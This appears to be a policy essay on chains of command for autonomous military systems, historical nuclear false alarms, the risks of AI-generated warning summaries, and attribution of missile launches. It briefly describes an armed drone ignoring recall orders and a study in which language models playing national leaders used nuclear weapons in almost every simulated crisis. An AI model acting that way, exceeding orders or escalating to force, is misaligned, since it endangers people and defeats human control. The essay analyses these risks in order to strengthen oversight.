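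Until the command exists, the Pentagon's direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems has the lead. This small office runs the transition under the name Project Agincourt. Its chief executive, Owen West, and chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets target dates of 7 January 2027 for having a nominee for commander and 1 October for a first working capability.

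Congress may not support the new command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes doubts at the top of the House Armed Services Committee, while the Senate committee's bill would create a similar command under another name. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but according to National Law Review, the President can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. Even on that reading, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers might need legislation. Without legislation, Hegseth could still delegate powers he already has, according to the November memo, but the new lines of authority could then rest on memos that he or a successor could change.

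Some of these changes should help. A single headquarters that hears about every drone fault could warn units in Korea about a problem found in Texas. No one is clearly responsible for doing that now. There is also a precedent for sharing control. US Special Operations Command trains and equips its forces, while regional commanders normally have operational control of those working in their areas.

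The transition is riskier. The portfolio manager advises on investment and strategy, while the services keep most of the money and run most programmes. A Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare handles operational testing, training and deployment. The Army is creating its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a separate acquisition executive for autonomy. An Army drone that fails to return when recalled in the Middle East during 2027 could concern all of them, as well as Central Command, and none of the published plans specifies whom the operator should call. The simplest interim rule is that the operator reports first to the regional commander's chain, which forwards the report to everyone else.

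Project Agincourt also aims to bring operators and manufacturers closer together and move "decisions and dollars" towards the front. A company engineer working beside a drone unit could fix a fault the same day. But the engineer could also change software without the task force knowing, which would make the next odd movement on the screen harder to explain.

### When the contractor could stop it

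The engineers who maintain a system may be the first to see that it is failing and the only people who know how to stop every copy. But NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, limits what they can do. It orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

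This makes sense because a company could otherwise switch off a system during a war because it disliked the war. Intruders could also target a remote switch in a company's office. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations links this instruction to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic.

The memorandum does not make clear whether "without … approval" applies to all the listed acts or only to modification. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* applies it to all of them, so that a vendor may disable a system once the government agrees. If it applies only to modification, vendors could not keep a means of disabling a system even with approval. The first reading makes more sense, since the government would gain nothing by denying itself a shutdown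 that it wanted. The memorandum also does not name the official who can approve.

The lieutenant is part of the government, so the clause does not restrict her, and she can stop her vessels as her orders allow. The clause matters when she can't stop them because the control link is dead or the same fault is spreading through the fleet. Suppose the manufacturer's night engineer sees that a new update is making vessels ignore recalls, and could send a command that stops them all. The engineer must first find an official with authority to approve it. If that takes until morning, dangerous vessels will run until then because of a rule meant to keep systems available to troops.

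A contract could avoid the delay by naming a duty officer who can approve a shutdown at any hour, or by giving approval in advance for stated emergencies. The duty officer would have to check with the task force first, because a fleet-wide stop might leave a convoy unprotected. A cautious firm could fear for its contract even over a single emergency stop, so the contract should say that a good-faith shutdown request does not count against the firm.

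The proposed reporting deadlines would not help here. S. 4656, U.S. Senator Gillibrand's bill on military AI, would give a supplier 72 hours to report theft or tampering and seven days to report "unauthorized autonomous action". Those limits suit an investigation, but an engineer who sees armed vessels failing to respond to recall orders needs a telephone number to call immediately.

### The HALO Act's remedy

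Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, on 8 June to address unclear command lines. The bill would require the Secretary of Defense to issue rules giving operations with AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons a clear chain of command that mirrors the one for operations without them. The Secretary would also have to identify a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed.

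Modeling the reporting chain for autonomous systems on the ordinary chain of command is mostly a sound idea. Troops already know the ordinary chain, and a special one for machines would add another boundary where reports could get lost. But the ordinary chain separates operational from administrative control, so the reporting chain would too. It would also leave out contractors, who may matter a great deal to a drone unit even though they seldom matter to a rifle company during a fight.

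The definition of the designated commander makes this worse. The designated commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain who exercises "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon. For Vessel Four, the operational line leads to the combatant commander and the administrative line to the Commandant of the Marine Corps, both four-star officers. If seniority broke the tie, accountability for the vessel could move from one to the other when the senior of the two retired.

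Even if the definition named only one commander, that officer would be too senior. The designated commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force and review any attack on a previously unauthorised target. A four-star officer can't do that for every drone in a region, and the section does not provide for delegation. A better definition would designate the lowest-ranking officer with operational control and the power to stop the weapon. A separate clause could name the administrative officer whom that commander must inform. A smaller drafting problem is that the rules would be due 90 days after enactment, but the Act would take effect only after 180 days.

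Other parts of the bill would help the person at the console more directly. They would write into law Directive 3000.09's requirement for clear shutdown procedures. An armed unmanned platform that lost communications could not pick new targets on its own, which would remove one of the worst possibilities when operators lose contact with a vessel. The Pentagon's testing director would keep a central record of failures and unintended behaviour. Personnel could report concerns to oversight officials confidentially and, in some cases, anonymously. Confidentiality would not extend to "significant misconduct", but the bill does not make clear whether this means misconduct by the reporter or by the person reported.

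### Accountability inside and outside the chain

NSPM-11 relies on commanders to keep AI under control. No outside regulator could have helped the lieutenant at 02:16, but commanders have the authority to stop a system and the clearances to learn what it was doing, and they can be on the phone in minutes.

However, the memorandum holds commanders responsible "at every level of command" only for the obligations listed just before that phrase, which concern free speech, bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. Those obligations do not mention a weapon that exceeds its orders. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a fisherman whose boat Vessel Four had sunk could not sue under it.

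Critics want oversight from outside the chain of command. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Their concerns are broader than rogue weapons, but their case is strongest when a superior has ordered silence. A chain of command is bad at discovering that a superior has suppressed a report, because the people above that superior never receive it.

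Outside bodies learn of events late, may lack access to classified records, and can be slow or partisan. They are therefore poorly suited to running an emergency, but they are a good choice to investigate, six months later, why a report stopped at battalion. For that they need records the battalion can't quietly edit. Automatically copying each report to an inspector general or a central register would help more than another statement that commanders are accountable.

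### The submarine B-59

All these remedies assume that the unit can reach somebody outside it. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 could not reach anyone. American destroyers had trapped it in the Atlantic and were dropping small explosive charges to signal that it should surface. The submarine was too deep to receive radio messages, its batteries were low and the heat aboard was severe. The Americans did not know that it carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but the submarine captains later said they never received it.

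Historians broadly agree on that much, and that B-59 surfaced without firing. They are less certain about what happened inside. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team aboard, recalled decades later that Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after consulting the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff.

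Other submariners from the group have questioned whether Savitsky gave such an order. In 1997, Arkhipov said the danger was greatest after the boat had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, firing, and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack. The popular story that Arkhipov alone refused in a formal vote goes beyond what Orlov described. Some captains recalled spoken advice that seemed to allow using nuclear weapons if the Americans breached the hull, while others understood that only Moscow could permit it.

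If Orlov was right, the crew's main safeguard was a second officer with enough standing to make the captain reconsider. That officer, Arkhipov, served on the brigade's staff and happened to be sailing in B-59. An armed unit that may lose contact with its superiors can arrange the same safeguard deliberately by requiring a second qualified officer to agree before anyone takes an irreversible step.

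## How a nuclear warning reaches the person who decides

The officers aboard the submarine B-59 could not ask Moscow whether a war had started. An American president facing a nuclear warning would be on a call with several headquarters, but would have only minutes to listen and would know little beyond what they reported.

### From the sensor to the conference call

The public record of this process is fullest for 1979 and 1980, when a run of false alarms prompted a Senate inquiry led by Hart and Goldwater. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), sets out each step. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then track the missile itself, within minutes if it came from a submarine near the coast and several minutes later if it came from a silo in the Soviet Union. Other things in the atmosphere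 and on the ground can look like a missile launch in infrared. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, something that causes a false detection in one should not cause one in the other.

The data go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that judges whether North America is under attack. In 1980 NORAD passed its results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its alternate site in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts, so a duty officer at SAC could compare NORAD's results with the data from those sensors.

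If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference call. The first level, a missile display conference, involved only duty officers. The second, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third, a missile attack conference, brought in the President. In the 18 months to June 1980, the posts held 147 display conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, and thousands more about routine matters. They held four threat assessment conferences in that period and had never held a missile attack conference.

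NORAD's stated confidence largely decided how far a warning rose. Under a White House notification list of February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference would become a missile attack conference at once if NORAD stated "medium" or "high" confidence in its assessment. The senior person on the call could then have the President connected without further clearance.

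The present system works in broadly the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President would join an emergency call on which the Defense Secretary, the Joint Chiefs' chairman and senior commanders would describe and assess the possible attack and explain the President's options.

### How many minutes are left

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives the warning times for different Cold War sensors. The table shows them beside the flight times.

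| Interval | Minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile from Russia to the United States | About 30 | Congressional Research Service; Hart and Goldwater give the same figure for Soviet missiles |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine closer to the US coast | About 15 | Congressional Research Service |
| Warning from infrared satellites introduced around 1970 | 25 to 30 | National Security Archive |
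| Warning from the early ballistic missile radars | About 15 | National Security Archive |
| Warning of a submarine launch from 1960s coastal radars | 3 to 7 | National Security Archive |
| President's time to hear the facts, review the options and decide | Under 10 | Outside analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service |

The last figure is what remains of the 30 minutes once the military has detected and assessed the attack, gathered everyone on the call, and set aside time to send the order and launch. If the missiles came from a nearby submarine, the same steps would have to fit into about 15 minutes, which might leave almost no time.

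The deadline is that tight only if the President wants to launch before the attack lands. Bombers can take off early and wait, and missile submarines at sea would probably survive, so the President can also choose to delay.

### Who orders and who transmits

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service treats this authority as inherent in the President's role as Commander in Chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, beginning with NSC-30, a 1948 National Security Council paper. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the rule by statute, but it doesn't affect an officer who receives an order. Under both views, the President doesn't need the agreement of Congress or the military, and neither can overrule the order.

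The President would choose from prepared war plans in the satchel that a military aide carries, or ask for an alternative if there were time. He would then use codes on a card to confirm his identity to officers at the Pentagon, and give the order to them and to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which took over SAC's nuclear role in 1992. STRATCOM would send the order to the crews.

Everyone on the call except the President advises, authenticates or transmits. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the President understood its implications. The STRATCOM commander advises the President and then carries out the decision. The Secretary of Defense, who normally stands between the President and the combatant commanders,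 has no veto either.

A senior commander can still question whether an order is lawful, for example because it would kill civilians in numbers disproportionate to any military gain. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, has written that the military must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. That is plausible for a first strike planned over several days, when lawyers and commanders have time to argue, but during an apparent attack a commander would have perhaps a minute to object.

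A launch crew can question much less. It checks that the order is authentic, meaning it came from the proper source in the proper form, and then carries it out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and mistakes at missile sites from causing an unauthorised launch. Those reforms were not meant to let crews review the President's judgement.

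### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had rescued downed airmen in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his instructor after a class how he could tell whether a president who ordered a launch was sane. He had assumed that some check prevented one person from launching on a whim.

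The Air Force took Hering off the course. He appealed, and told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to obey only lawful orders, so he had to know how to recognise one. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". The board recommended his discharge, and after about two years of appeals he left the service and became a long-distance lorry driver. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that he had been expecting promotion to lieutenant colonel. He told its author, who had dedicated a book to him, that he would ask the question again.

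The Air Force had a reasonable argument against letting missile crews question a launch order. Two officers underground cannot see the warning data or hear the conference call, so they have almost no basis for judging whether a strike is lawful. An enemy might also doubt that the United States would retaliate if every crew could demand an explanation. But the same reasoning supported telling Hering who above him would examine the order and what they could do about it. He had raised his doubt in training, the safest time to do so, and other trainees could see what happened to him.

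Authentication shows who sent an order, but an order from a president acting irrationally could still pass every check. Slate repeats a report that during Watergate the Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, told commanders to consult him before carrying out any unusual order from President Nixon. If he did, he may have made a rash launch less likely, but he also gave those commanders a second superior to satisfy when the law recognised only the president.

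### NORAD, 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent the display to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a memorandum to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. The satellites showed none either. The officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, eight minutes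 passed between the first test data and NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way.

By then ten fighters and the President's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without him aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that bomber crews also boarded their aircraft and that missile crews went on the highest alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no US nuclear force had raised its alert. His account is closer to the event, though he had reason to reassure the President.

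Reporting on the official inquiry, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), said that months of testing could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Journalists had heard a more definite explanation, that somebody had loaded the wrong tape.

The best-known story about this alarm is probably misdated. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, wrote that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski wanted confirmation before he called the President, and he learned in a third call that the other sensors showed nothing. But the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, so if the first call happened as Gates described, it belongs to another incident.

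### NORAD, June 1980

A fault in the reporting system itself caused the next alarms. NORAD checked that the lines were working by continuously sending the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared the message began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Brown's second memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), gives the timing for 3 June.

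| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200. No other post shows any. |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200. Its duty officer calls a missile display conference. |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already. The duty officer moves to a threat assessment conference. |
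| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert. |

SAC's staff telephoned NORAD almost at once, and NORAD correctly answered that it had no sign of a launch. But NORAD could not explain what SAC was seeing, because its own screens received the data by a different route and it had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The decisive evidence, as in November, was that the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

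Ending the alarm took longer than recognising that it was false. The duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered precautions. The crew of the Pacific Command's airborne command post responded to the type of call rather than to what was said on it, and took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

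Three days later the fault came back, despite a software change meant to catch it. SAC's crews started their engines again, and their alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown told Carter he considered the situation "very serious". He wanted to be sure that repeated false alarms would not lead people to ignore a real one.

NORAD then removed missile counts from the line-check message and gave its staff a display of everything they sent out. The command posts also kept a secure telephone line open, which Brzezinski (1980) described as a way to override false computer data. A Pentagon staff paper, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, says that under a new rule SAC would hold its crews back until NORAD reported medium or high confidence, or until data arrived directly from the sensors.

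Brown and the senators were reassured that people had caught the machines' mistakes. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic, because the same errors could have turned out worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Such a test had taken place less than three months earlier, on 14 March 1980. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the warning system had detected real Soviet launches near the Kuril Islands, and that the area one missile might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once both missiles had come down in Kamchatka. If the chip had failed that evening, an officer checking the sensors would have found real missiles in the air.

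### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, telephoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm.

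Petrov decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false. He later gave several reasons: he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted a system that had been rushed into service, and the operators watching the satellite's images could see no missile. Ground radars were the independent check, but they could not detect missiles that far away, so they could confirm his judgement only after he had given it. He recalled that 23 minutes passed before he was sure. Investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flare of missile engines.

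Petrov's written orders are not public, and most of what is known about them comes from interviews he gave after the Soviet Union collapsed. His job was to report launches to his superiors, and he had no authority to fire anything. He said that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting, though everyone knew that each second of delay left the leadership less time. It is therefore hard to say whether he disobeyed. He reported promptly, but he gave his own conclusion when his superiors probably expected the computer's.

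His commander praised him at first. Investigators then criticised him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm, and he answered that he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He received no reward, moved to a less sensitive post and retired early, but said that nobody had forced him out. It is too strong to say, as many do, that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, because several people above him would have had to believe the warning, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a launch decision needed confirmation from several sources. But he did keep his superiors from receiving a false report endorsed by an officer, in the same month that Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and when relations with Washington were very bad.

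Radar can also give false warnings. In 1995, a Norwegian weather rocket appeared on Russian radars to be the start of an American attack, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

### Reporting what the sensor shows and what it means

An alarm five weeks before the first NORAD incident shows how easily people confuse data with a judgement about the data. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, on a threat assessment call. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that it was "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

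The radar had detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. NORAD could truthfully say that the radar was working well, but someone listening at four in the morning could easily take that to mean an attack was probable.

Odom wrote that the rules called for the duty officer to start a NUCFLASH call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman. The officer considered it but waited. No second radar had confirmed the track, and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom pointed out that the White House could have connected the President instantly, but the President would have heard only uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made".

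Both this officer and Petrov guessed right, but their success is a poor argument for letting duty officers decide alone what their superiors hear. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even, but he reported a false alarm without mentioning that doubt. If the missiles had been real, his superiors would have lost several minutes because he had sounded certain. If he had reported only the computer's reading, they would have heard of five launches at the highest reliability, but not his reasons for doubt.

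He could have reported both together: "The satellite system shows five launches at its highest reliability. The operators see no missile, and radar can't confirm yet. I believe it is false, but I'm not sure." A report like this takes ten seconds, and it lets a superior with other information, such as a radar report from another site, change the conclusion without having to work out what the duty officer saw.

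Hart and Goldwater applied a similar idea to whole commands. They recommended keeping the people who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those responsible for responding, because the two jobs need different judgements under great pressure. A commander who has only minutes to save the bombers has good reason to assume the worst, which makes it harder to assess a radar track accurately.

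### When AI filters or summarises the warning

In 1979 and early 1980, duty officers held about 3,700 routine conferences over stray detections and changes to the sensors. An AI program that sorted such reports faster could give the President a few more minutes to decide. It could also have noticed at once, on 3 June 1980, that Strategic Air Command's screen showed 200 missiles while the Pentagon's showed none. The Pentagon has not published how much AI its warning system uses.

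But it could also remove the clues that saved people in those incidents. Officers recognised the June alarms as false because the numbers on the displays jumped about, missiles had supposedly landed but nobody had noticed any impacts, and the sensor columns were empty. A fluent summary reading "about 200 missiles inbound, high confidence" would have repeated the error without these signs that something was wrong. People also tend to give way to a machine that disagrees with them, as Holbrook and colleagues found in drone experiments.

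A program that combines satellite and radar data can also make it harder to check one against the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor independently gives a false sign of attack on one day in 1,000. Both would do so on the same day about once in a million days. If the President's advisers see only the program's summary, and on one day in 1,000 it wrongly reports that both sensors show an attack, they will see what looks like a confirmed attack a thousand times as often.

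The program would also be difficult to train. No country has ever recorded a mass nuclear attack, so developers would have to use simulations. The false attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 came from a simulation. A program trained on similar simulations might have rated it as more convincing than a real attack, which would be messier.

Official promises mostly cover the decision to use nuclear weapons rather than the warnings that inform it. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over that decision. Herbert Lin of Stanford University argued in Arms Control Today in September 2025 that such agreement leaves much unsettled about AI elsewhere in nuclear command. A White House framework of October 2024 had gone further than the two presidents, barring US agencies from removing the human from actions critical to "informing"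 the President's nuclear decisions as well as carrying them out. But an officer who reads out a summary without being able to check it might still satisfy that rule.

Experiments have also focused on the decision. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported that three leading language models, playing national leaders in 21 simulated crises, used nuclear weapons in almost every game. This is a good reason not to ask a model what the President should do, but Payne did not test how well a model would summarise a radar report. A more useful test would give a model the records of 3 October 1979 and 3 June 1980 and see whether duty officers who read its summaries spotted the errors as quickly as the officers on duty at the time did.

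Until somebody has done that, the duty officer should see any AI summary beside the sensors' own readings, which should arrive by a route the program cannot alter. The officer should also tell the conference which statements come from a sensor and which from the program. If the two disagree, the officer should say so in the first sentence of the report.

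## Working out who launched and who gave the order

Suppose one missile really is in the air. Satellites and radar both show it, and the duty officer has told the President that the warning is real. The President still doesn't know who attacked. Officials call finding this out "attribution", which involves three questions: where the missile came from, whose forces fired it, and whether anyone with authority ordered them to.

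The country that owns a missile may not have ordered its launch. A missile launched from a Russian silo field almost certainly belongs to Russia, but a crew, a fault or an intruder might have launched it without an order from Moscow. One launched from the middle of the Atlantic could belong to any of several navies. The danger is that a government learns where a missile came from, which is usually the easiest part, and acts as though it also knew who ordered the launch.

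The times in this table are rough.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Launch point | Within a minute or two | Sunlight can look like a launch, and small or low-flying missiles may escape notice |
| Radar tracks | Launch point and target | Minutes | A missile that turns in flight has no simple path to trace back |
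| Wreckage and fallout | Who made the weapon | Hours for wreckage, days to weeks for fallout | The maker may not be the one who fired it |
| Intercepted communications | Who fired, and sometimes who ordered it | Minutes to years | Recordings are incomplete, and somebody may have staged them |
| The launching state's own records | All three | Minutes if the unit reported at once, otherwise months | The state may lie, or may not know |

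### Where the missile came from

Infrared satellites detect a large missile before it has moved far, so they can locate the launch point well. Once its engines burn out, a ballistic missile coasts along a path determined mostly by gravity. A radar that tracks part of that path can calculate the rest, forwards to the target and backwards to the launch site. If both methods lead to the same silo field, any dispute over which country owns it will be short.

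Cruise missiles are harder to trace because they fly under power and can turn. Their track leads back only to where radar first detected them, which may be far from the launcher.

Satellites may locate a submarine launch exactly without revealing whose submarine it was, because any country's submarines can sail in the open ocean. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India all operate submarines built to carry nuclear ballistic missiles. Analysts would have to narrow the list by how the missile burned and accelerated, and by what their own navy knew about where each submarine was. Britain draws its Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, so even if an officer in Moscow identified the missile perfectly, he could not tell from the missile alone whether the launch was British or American.

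The source of an explosion in a remote ocean can stay unknown for decades. On 22 September 1979 a US satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, between Africa and Antarctica. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts thought it was and suspected Israel, perhaps with South African help. No government has ever claimed responsibility. Nobody was hurt, so no president had to decide within minutes what had happened and who was responsible.

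### Whose forces fired it

If a missile crashes without exploding, investigators can often identify its type from the parts within hours. A nuclear explosion destroys most of that evidence, so laboratories analyse the fallout instead. The mixture of uranium, plutonium and fission products shows what the bomb contained and roughly how advanced its design was.

Aircraft first have to collect samples of the fallout. In 1949 a US aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test five days after the explosion, and President Truman announced the test 20 days after that. Modern laboratories work faster, but firmly matching fallout to its source would still take far longer than a missile's flight. Laboratories would also need something to compare the fallout with, and states keep the composition of their bomb material secret.

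Even a perfect match identifies only who made the bomb, since a thief could have stolen it. Ordinary missile wreckage has the same limitation. India and Russia developed the BrahMos cruise missile together (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*), and India has since sold it to the Philippines. An investigator who finds a BrahMos engine must therefore still work out which of the missile's users fired it.

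Intercepted communications can identify a launch unit much sooner, because a listening station may already have recorded its radio traffic. But analysts still have to find the right recording, translate it and judge whether it is genuine. They also can't infer much from radio silence, since a launch order may travel by buried cable.

### Whether anyone ordered it

A missile launched without orders produces the same heat, track and fallout as one of the same type launched on orders. The size of the attack is the only clue sensors provide, and it is indirect. Stanislav Petrov reasoned in 1983 that a government trying to disarm its enemy would be unlikely to begin with a handful of missiles. But a government might launch that few to frighten its enemy or destroy one command post.

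The loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 shows that finding out who gave an order can take much longer than finding out who owned the weapon. On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. Ukraine published intercepted telephone calls within hours. An international team led by Dutch prosecutors named the launch site in 2016 and traced the launcher to a Russian air defence brigade in 2018. In 2023 the team suspended its work without enough evidence to prosecute the launcher's crew or whoever ordered them to fire. Prosecutors need stronger proof than a president does, and Russia denied involvement throughout, but the investigators had more than eight years.

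In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. A launch the chairman did not order would therefore be unauthorised, but only people inside the system could tell whether the chairman had ordered it.

Predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, makes it harder to establish who ordered a launch. President Eisenhower gave some US commanders such authority in the late 1950s. A commander who fired under it would have been authorized to do so even if the president did not know about the launch. National leaders could then truthfully say "we did not order this" and still mislead anyone who took that to mean the commander had acted without authority.

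The launching state therefore holds most of the useful evidence: its log of orders, the crew's account, the software records, and any reports of trouble before the launch. Those early reports are especially persuasive because the people who made them did not yet need an excuse. If three headquarters logged the Marine lieutenant's 02:16 report about Vessel Four, American diplomats can point to it when the vessel reaches foreign waters at 02:44. The same report first made at 03:00, after the vessel had arrived, would look like a cover story.

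Divided command lines make a truthful denial slower and riskier. If two headquarters could have tasked the unit, officials in the capital have to ask both before they can say that nobody did. If they ask only one and have to correct their denial an hour later, their next statement will be harder to believe.

### The BrahMos launch of 9 March 2022

India's accidental launch of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan is a rare case of these questions arising between two nuclear-armed states. The missile was unarmed and hurt nobody.

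Dawn (2022) reported the Pakistani military's account of the flight. At 18:43 an air defence centre detected a fast object 104 km inside India, at 40,000 feet. The object flew south-west for 70 to 80 km, then turned right towards Pakistan. It came down near the city of Mian Channu at 18:50, after covering its last 124 km in three minutes and 44 seconds. It had passed close to several airliners. Pakistani officers had about seven minutes between detection and impact, and the missile was still over India for roughly half of that time.

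People on the ground first speculated that a training aircraft or a drone had crashed. By the next day, according to The Hindu's *Supersonic projectile from India entered our airspace*, the military had examined the debris and said it came from a surface-to-surface missile that was "certainly unarmed".

The launch site was less certain. Pakistan put it near Sirsa, while a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post named Ambala, a garrison town north of Delhi. Sirsa may simply be near where Pakistan's radar first detected the missile, already in flight. Indian sources told ThePrint that Pakistan's published trajectory was wrong and proved that Pakistan could not track the missile. They had an obvious interest in belittling Pakistan's defences, but its figures do look inconsistent. A flight of 124 km in 224 seconds averages just under Mach 1.9 at that altitude, whereas the military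 gave the speed as Mach 2.5 to 3. The missile may have slowed as it came down. These discrepancies did not create doubt about which country the missile came from.

The danger was that Pakistan did not know whether anyone had ordered the launch. Its military spokesman publicly attributed no intention to India and left New Delhi to explain, according to the Stimson Center. But unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile for a retaliatory strike, then held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss. If those sources were right, the assessment raised enough doubt to stop a strike before anyone could prove what had happened, which is what early attribution has to do.

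India did little to help. NDTV's *Indian Missile Accident Nearly Led to Pak Retaliation*, citing the same Bloomberg report, says India did not use the hotline between the two armies' commanders. India admitted the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened and a day after Pakistan's press conference, according to The Wire (2022). DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) quotes India's short statement, which blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance.

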